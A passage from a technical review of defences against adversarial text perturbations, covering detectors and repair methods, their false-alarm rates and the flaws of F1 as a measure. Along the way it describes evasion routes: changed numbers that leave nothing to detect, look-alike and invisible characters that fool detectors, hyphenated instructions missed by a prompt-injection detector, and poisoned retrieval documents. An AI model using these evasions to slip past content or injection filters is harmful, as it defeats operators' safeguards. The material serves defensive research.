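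The result also casts doubt on Zhu, Zhang and colleagues' argument that repairs fail because they correct either a corrupted word's content or the disproportionate attention the model gives it, but not both. A correct replacement fixes both, because the model recomputes its attention from the repaired text. The failures are more likely to come from words that were replaced incorrectly or left unchanged.

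### Why a changed number leaves nothing to detect

Suppose a problem begins "A box holds 48 pens" and a swap turns 48 into 84. The new number is no rarer than the old one, splits into no more tokens and fits the sentence equally well. All three signals therefore fail, and so would a better detector that sees only this sentence. This is an example of the zero distance between clean and altered text described earlier. Some changed numbers can be detected, for example if a week has nine days or a list no longer adds up to its stated total, but most quantities in a word problem could plausibly have had other values.

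If an attack changed 48 to 84 in a maths problem, a spelling corrector could not repair it even if a detector flagged it, because 84 is a valid numeral. DISP's method would do no better, because the nearest neighbour of a number's embedding is likely to be another number. Replacing "original" with "imaginative" in a review preserves the praise, which the rest of the review often confirms, but replacing 48 with 50 in a maths problem changes the answer, and the correct value usually appears nowhere else in the problem.

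Much of the damage to arithmetic comes from swaps that hit numbers. Among GSM8K problems that the models had solved without swaps, the answer became wrong in 77% of cases when a swap hit a number and 33% when it did not. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues ran a more controlled test on arithmetic problems with an added irrelevant sentence. Swaps in the relevant part lowered accuracy by 21 points, while swaps in an equally long irrelevant part lowered it by 2.5, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

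This may also explain why swaps harmed all four main models more than keyboard errors did on GSM8K, but less on BoolQ. A swap within a number still leaves a number, while a keyboard error may put a letter among the digits, which the model can detect.

A model that reads 84 and correctly solves the problem for 84 pens is still marked wrong, because the benchmark's answer is for 48. Part of the measured loss, including part of GPT-5.4's, is therefore not a reasoning failure, and no change to the model could prevent it.

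### What F1 leaves out

F1 gives every perturbed token the same weight, regardless of how much it affects the victim model's answer. Suppose swaps corrupt 100 words in a set of arithmetic problems, and 15 of those words are numbers. A detector that finds the other 85 and wrongly flags 15 clean words has 85% precision and recall, so its F1 is 0.85. Even if the repair step restores all 85 words, the model will still give the wrong answer to every problem with a changed number.

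A defence with a lower detection F1 can also leave the victim model more accurate. For inserted characters on SST-2, the spelling corrector had an F1 of 0.66 and DISP had 0.93, but the victim model's accuracy was 90.8% with the corrector and 82.8% with DISP. The corrector found more of the misspellings and used their letters to restore the words, and its many false corrections had little effect on the sentiment of short sentences. DISP did better on IMDb, where the corrector made far more false corrections.

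Developers can separate these effects by filling in the original tokens, as Zhou and colleagues did on SST-2. For tasks such as arithmetic, they would also need recall for each kind of token, because a detector can have high overall recall and still miss every changed number.

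## False alarms on clean and naturally noisy text

On clean text, the detector may wrongly flag a token as perturbed, the system may reject the text, or a repair may change the victim model's prediction. A method can do badly on one of these and well on another.

### From flagged words to changed predictions

In Zhou and colleagues' tests of DISP on IMDb reviews, the spelling corrector wrongly changed about 21 clean words for every word the attack had altered. If each review contained one altered word, the corrector wrongly changed 8% of all words, and a system that rejected any review with a changed word would reject almost every clean one. But running the corrector on unattacked reviews lowered the victim model's accuracy only from 94.3% to 91.9%.

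The table gives the victim's percentage accuracy on unattacked text with each defence in the study. The last two rows show its accuracy after Zhou and colleagues retrained it on attacked texts, either by adding them to the training data or by drawing new ones in each pass through the data.

| Defence | SST-2 | IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 94.3 |
| Spelling corrector | 91.7 | 91.9 |
| DISP | 92.3 | 93.8 |
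| Corrector, then DISP | 92.0 | 94.0 |
| Attacked texts added | 91.7 | 93.9 |
| New attacks in every pass | 91.9 | 90.0 |

DISP doesn't lower accuracy on SST-2 and lowers it by half a point on IMDb, far less than retraining with new attacks in every pass does. On IMDb, the corrector lowers accuracy less when DISP runs after it, perhaps because DISP flags some of the corrector's bad replacements and finds words that fit the context better.

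False alarms do less harm in film reviews than in some other text, because a corrector can turn an actor's name into an ordinary word without making the review less favourable. The same change could mislead a classifier that sorts news by topic. In arithmetic problems, a wrong replacement can do more harm than the misspelling, as the tests of repair showed.

Accuracy can also hide changed predictions, because some changes correct the victim's mistakes. Let b be the share of clean texts on which a defence turns a right answer into a wrong one, and c the share on which it does the opposite. With two classes,

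loss of accuracy = b − c, and share of predictions changed = b + c.

The victim was wrong on 7.7% of SST-2 sentences, so c is at most 7.7%. DISP left accuracy unchanged, so b equals c, and the share of changed predictions could be anywhere from 0% to 15.4%. On IMDb, the range is 0.5% to 11.9% for DISP and 2.4% to 13.8% for the corrector. The true figures are probably well below the upper limits, which assume that the defence corrected all the victim's mistakes.

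Developers can remove this uncertainty by running the victim model on each text before and after repair and counting how often its answer changes. This doesn't require correct labels, so operators can do it on ordinary traffic as long as attacks are rare.

Rejected texts should be counted separately from accuracy loss. In the test by Mozes and colleagues, a copy of DISP wrongly flagged 9.4% of clean IMDb reviews, a rate that can't be inferred from a half-point loss of accuracy.

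### Ten per cent as the usual standard

Yoo and colleagues set the false-positive rate in their benchmark at 10% of clean inputs. They wrote that the right level depends on how much safety matters in the application, and that the standard should become stricter as detectors improve. Four years later, the tests of RTD-Guard still used 10%.

Many studies also test on equal numbers of attacked and clean texts. Besides making precision look better than it would be in normal use, this makes F1 insensitive to false alarms. If TPR is the true-positive rate and FPR the false-positive rate, then on a balanced test set

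F1 = 2·TPR / (1 + TPR + FPR).

For a detector that catches 95% of attacks, the results are as follows.

| False-positive rate | F1 on a balanced test | False alarms per 100,000 clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.927 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.969 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.974 | 100 |

Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% could decide whether a service can use the detector, but it raises F1 by less than half a point. Another detector that caught 1% more of the attacks but raised ten times as many false alarms would have about the same F1.

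FGWS, the word-frequency detector, is one of the few detectors with results at the stricter false-alarm rates of 1% and 5%. Mozes and colleagues retuned its frequency threshold on validation texts for each rate, with RoBERTa as the attacked model. They consider the detection rates high enough to be useful without too many false alarms, although even the best detection rate on SST-2's short sentences was only about two thirds. The published ranges combine results at both false-alarm rates, so the detection rates at 1% may lie mostly in the lower part of those ranges.

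A low false-positive rate is also hard to verify. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n clean texts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% therefore requires about 3,000 clean texts with no false alarms. Many of the test sets described earlier are too small for that.

### Short texts

WDR, which deletes one word at a time, did worse on short film reviews. *Universal detection method for mitigating adversarial text attacks through token loss information* (2024) presents LBD-UAA, a detector with a similar weakness. It targets universal triggers, which are fixed strings of words that push a classifier towards a wrong answer whatever text they are added to.

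LBD-UAA removes each token in turn, runs the rest of the text through the model and records the loss. The loss varies little across these runs when the text is clean, but removing part of the trigger from an attacked text changes it much more. The detector flags the text when the variation exceeds a threshold.

On evenly mixed test sets, the detector's best true-positive rate was 99.6% and its best false-positive rate was 6.8%. It also caught an average of 87% to 94% of texts altered by PWWS and three kinds of TextBugger edit, so it can detect more than triggers.

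The result for short texts is unclear because the Chinese and English abstracts disagree. In the English version, a special threshold reduced the false-positive rate on short samples *to* 50%. In the Chinese version, a preliminary check reduced the rate of misjudgements on short samples *by* about 50%. The Chinese version is more plausible, since a detector that still flagged half of all clean short texts would perform poorly. But it omits the starting rate, so neither version gives a usable false-positive rate for short texts.

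### Odd spellings without an automated attack

*Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee and colleagues, 2022) collected more than 600,000 unusual spellings written by people. Some writers stretch words for emphasis ("diiirty"), add hyphens ("de-pres-sion") or use capitals to make a point ("democRATs"). Others swap letters for look-alikes ("mor0ns"), often to get past a filter.

The program that found these spellings, ANTHRO, works in three steps:

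1. It takes about 18 million sentences from nine sources, mainly hateful or toxic comments, tweets and sensitive search queries.
2. It gives every word a code for its sound. The code keeps the first letter or letters and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with similar sounds sharing a digit. It treats look-alikes such as "0" and "o" as the same character.
3. For a given word, it retrieves all the words that have the same code and differ by no more than a set number of single-character edits.

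"Dirty" and "dirrrty" both have the code DI630 and are two edits apart, so ANTHRO lists the second as a version of the first. The method can't distinguish deliberate changes from typos, and the collection probably contains many typos. It also counts spellings as separate when they differ only in capitalization. The 600,000 figure is the number of distinct spellings, so it doesn't measure how often a detector would encounter them.

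Le and colleagues also checked how many machine-made misspellings people use. They had each attack generate versions of five common swear words, then looked for versions that at least 50 people had used on Reddit. They repeated the check with over 3,000 offensive words and 34 million comments on news sites, this time counting any version that appeared at least once.

| Source of the spellings | Also used on Reddit | Also found in news comments |
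|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |
| ANTHRO | 82.4% | 55.7% |

The Reddit figures for VIPER and DeepWordBug rest on only 31 spellings each, while TextBugger's 51.6% rests on 244. About half of TextBugger's misspellings are also common on Reddit, but the training data for TextBugger detectors labels them "perturbed". When the surrounding words are the same too, the detector cannot tell the attack from ordinary writing. The overlap is much smaller for the longer list of words, so swear words are probably an extreme case.

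It is also not always clear what counts as a false alarm. Someone who types "mor0ns" to get past a moderation filter has perturbed a token to change a model's output, even without attack software, but someone who types "dirrrty" for emphasis is not attacking anything. Correcting both spellings does little harm in a toxicity filter and may help it, whereas rejecting both comments penalises the second writer for a stylistic spelling.

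Some of these habits also resemble edits that detectors have missed. CommandSans, which detects instructions to AI systems, missed instructions with hyphens inserted inside words. Training it to delete hyphenated words could cause false alarms on ordinary text from people who write "de-pres-sion".

### Typing errors, dialect and second-language writing

No published study appears to measure how often a token-level perturbation detector flags clean text written in a dialect or in the writer's second language. The closest evidence is ELECTRA's high rate of false flags on clean tweets. But tweets contain typing errors, slang, user names and links, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

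Some measurements come from two neighbouring fields. *RevPRAG* (2024) tests a detector of poisoned documents, which an attacker plants so that a language model will retrieve them and repeat a false answer. Detection hardly changed when GPT-4o added spelling and grammar errors to 10% of the words in half of the clean texts. The detector uses the language model's activations to classify each input as a whole. It has an advantage over detectors that look for misspellings, because poisoned documents are usually well written and so the attack does not resemble typing errors.

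The other field is the detection of machine-written text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) applies attackers' edits to human-written texts and counts how many each detector then flags as machine-written. Nine detectors each used a threshold that flagged 1% of the unedited texts. The table gives the percentage of human-written texts flagged after each edit, for four of the nine.

| Detector | No edit | Misspellings | Missing articles | Paraphrase | Look-alike characters | Invisible characters |
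|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 98 |
| Binoculars | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 | 62 |
| Lastde | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 71 | 10 |
| RoBERTa classifier | 1 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Misspellings and missing articles, which are common in second-language English, left the false-alarm rate at 1% or below for all nine detectors of machine-written text. This does not show that perturbation detectors would do as well. Several detectors of machine-written text flag wording that is too predictable, and a misspelling makes a text less predictable. Perturbation detectors based on surprisal flag unpredictable wording, so the same misspelling pushes the score towards an alarm.

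The results for look-alike and invisible characters are more relevant, because a 1% false-alarm rate on tidy text can rise to 71% or 98% after a change most readers wouldn't notice. Such characters also occur without an attacker. Persian spelling uses an invisible character between some letters, many emoji contain one, and text copied from a web page can contain others.

### Names, technical terms and mixed languages

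The evidence on how often perturbation detectors wrongly flag names, technical terms and sentences that mix languages is mostly indirect. In the tests of RTD-Guard, names and rare terms were among the clean words that ELECTRA scored as least natural, but this ranking does not give a false-positive rate. Tokenizers also split rare names and technical terms into many subwords, as they do with misspellings, so a detector that relies on this splitting may mistake such words for misspellings.

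These false alarms repeatedly affect the same people. If a detector flags someone's surname and the service rejects all flagged text, the service will reject every message that person signs. Even with an average false-positive rate of 1%, a few users could have almost all their messages rejected.

Replacing look-alike characters before detection can corrupt text that mixes languages. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes a defence against such characters for a detector of machine-written text. A standard Unicode clean-up (NFKC) had no effect because it does not convert Cyrillic letters into the Latin letters they resemble, so the defence used a lookup table to convert them before the text reached the tokenizer. In an English message that quotes a Russian sentence, such a table would also replace some letters in the Russian words. Restricting it to words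 that mix the two alphabets would avoid most of this damage, but would miss words an attacker had written entirely in look-alikes.

### Setting thresholds by domain or length

One threshold may not be enough, so an operator can set a separate one for each kind of text, such as tweets, news and long reviews. In the same paper, a RoBERTa-based detector of machine-written text flagged 76.3% of abstracts that scientists had written when it used its default threshold.

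| Threshold | Human abstracts flagged | Machine-written text caught | Success of look-alike attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (default) | 76.3% | 98.5% | 30% |
| 0.9999 | 0% | 1.2% | 97% |

Formal human writing, unlike casual Reddit posts, scored similarly to machine-written text. With a separate threshold for abstracts, the strict setting would not have to apply to Reddit posts. This would help with the abstracts only if machine-written abstracts still scored higher than human-written ones.

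Setting a separate threshold for each kind and length of text requires many clean examples. The threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the highest-scoring 1% of clean examples, which is only two texts if the operator has 200. With six kinds of text, three length ranges and 1,000 examples for each combination, the operator would need 18,000 attack-free texts.

An attacker can also exploit the most lenient threshold. If the operator tolerates more odd words in tweets than in news, the attacker can make a text look like a tweet. Attackers can similarly exploit a list of spellings that the detector always accepts. When Le and colleagues used ANTHRO's spellings as an attack, they changed 71% to 82% of BERT's correct predictions on three kinds of abusive text, and 78% to 93% of RoBERTa's. A detector that accepted all these spellings would miss that attack.

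### Checking whether the prediction shifts

FGWS and RTD-Guard reject a text only if replacing or masking its suspicious words changes the victim model's confidence. This condition can greatly reduce the number of rejected texts. If the spelling corrector rejected a review only when its corrections changed the predicted class, the share of clean IMDb reviews it rejected would fall from nearly all to somewhere between 2.4% and 13.8%, the range calculated above.

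Most of the remaining false alarms occur on short texts and on texts that the victim model already classified with low confidence, such as a lukewarm review. The check also requires at least one extra run of the victim model, and it can miss attacks that change more words than the system masks or repairs.

Checking whether a correction changed the output is harder for a general language model than for a classifier. A classifier returns a few probabilities that a program can compare, but a chatbot may word its answer differently after a harmless correction. The system then has to decide whether the two answers differ in substance, and a wrong decision can cause a false alarm.

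### Sending doubtful cases to a person

A person can review flagged texts before the system rejects them. With 100,000 clean inputs a day and a false-positive rate of 10%, reviewers would receive 10,000 false alarms a day. At one minute each, checking them would take about 21 people working eight-hour days. A 1% rate would require just over two people.

An automatic step can reduce this load by repairing flagged texts and passing on only those that still look suspicious. But the repairs can introduce errors that don't trigger an alert. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 80 of 1,000 clean texts, and the repair step settles 75 of them and sends 5 to a reviewer. If a fifth of the settled repairs turned a right answer into a wrong one, 15 wrong answers would go out unreviewed. An operator who counted only the alerts would see a rate of 0.5% and miss these errors.

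Reviewers also make mistakes, and an attacker can try to cause them. Le and colleagues showed people pairs of comments, one altered by ANTHRO and the other by TextBugger, and asked which one a human was more likely to have written. Both crowd workers and professional annotators tended to choose ANTHRO's, so reviewers would probably dismiss many of its attacks as ordinary typing. Some participants said they had seen similar spellings on Reddit or YouTube. A reviewer who doesn't know how a particular community writes could make the opposite mistake and treat its normal spelling as an attack.
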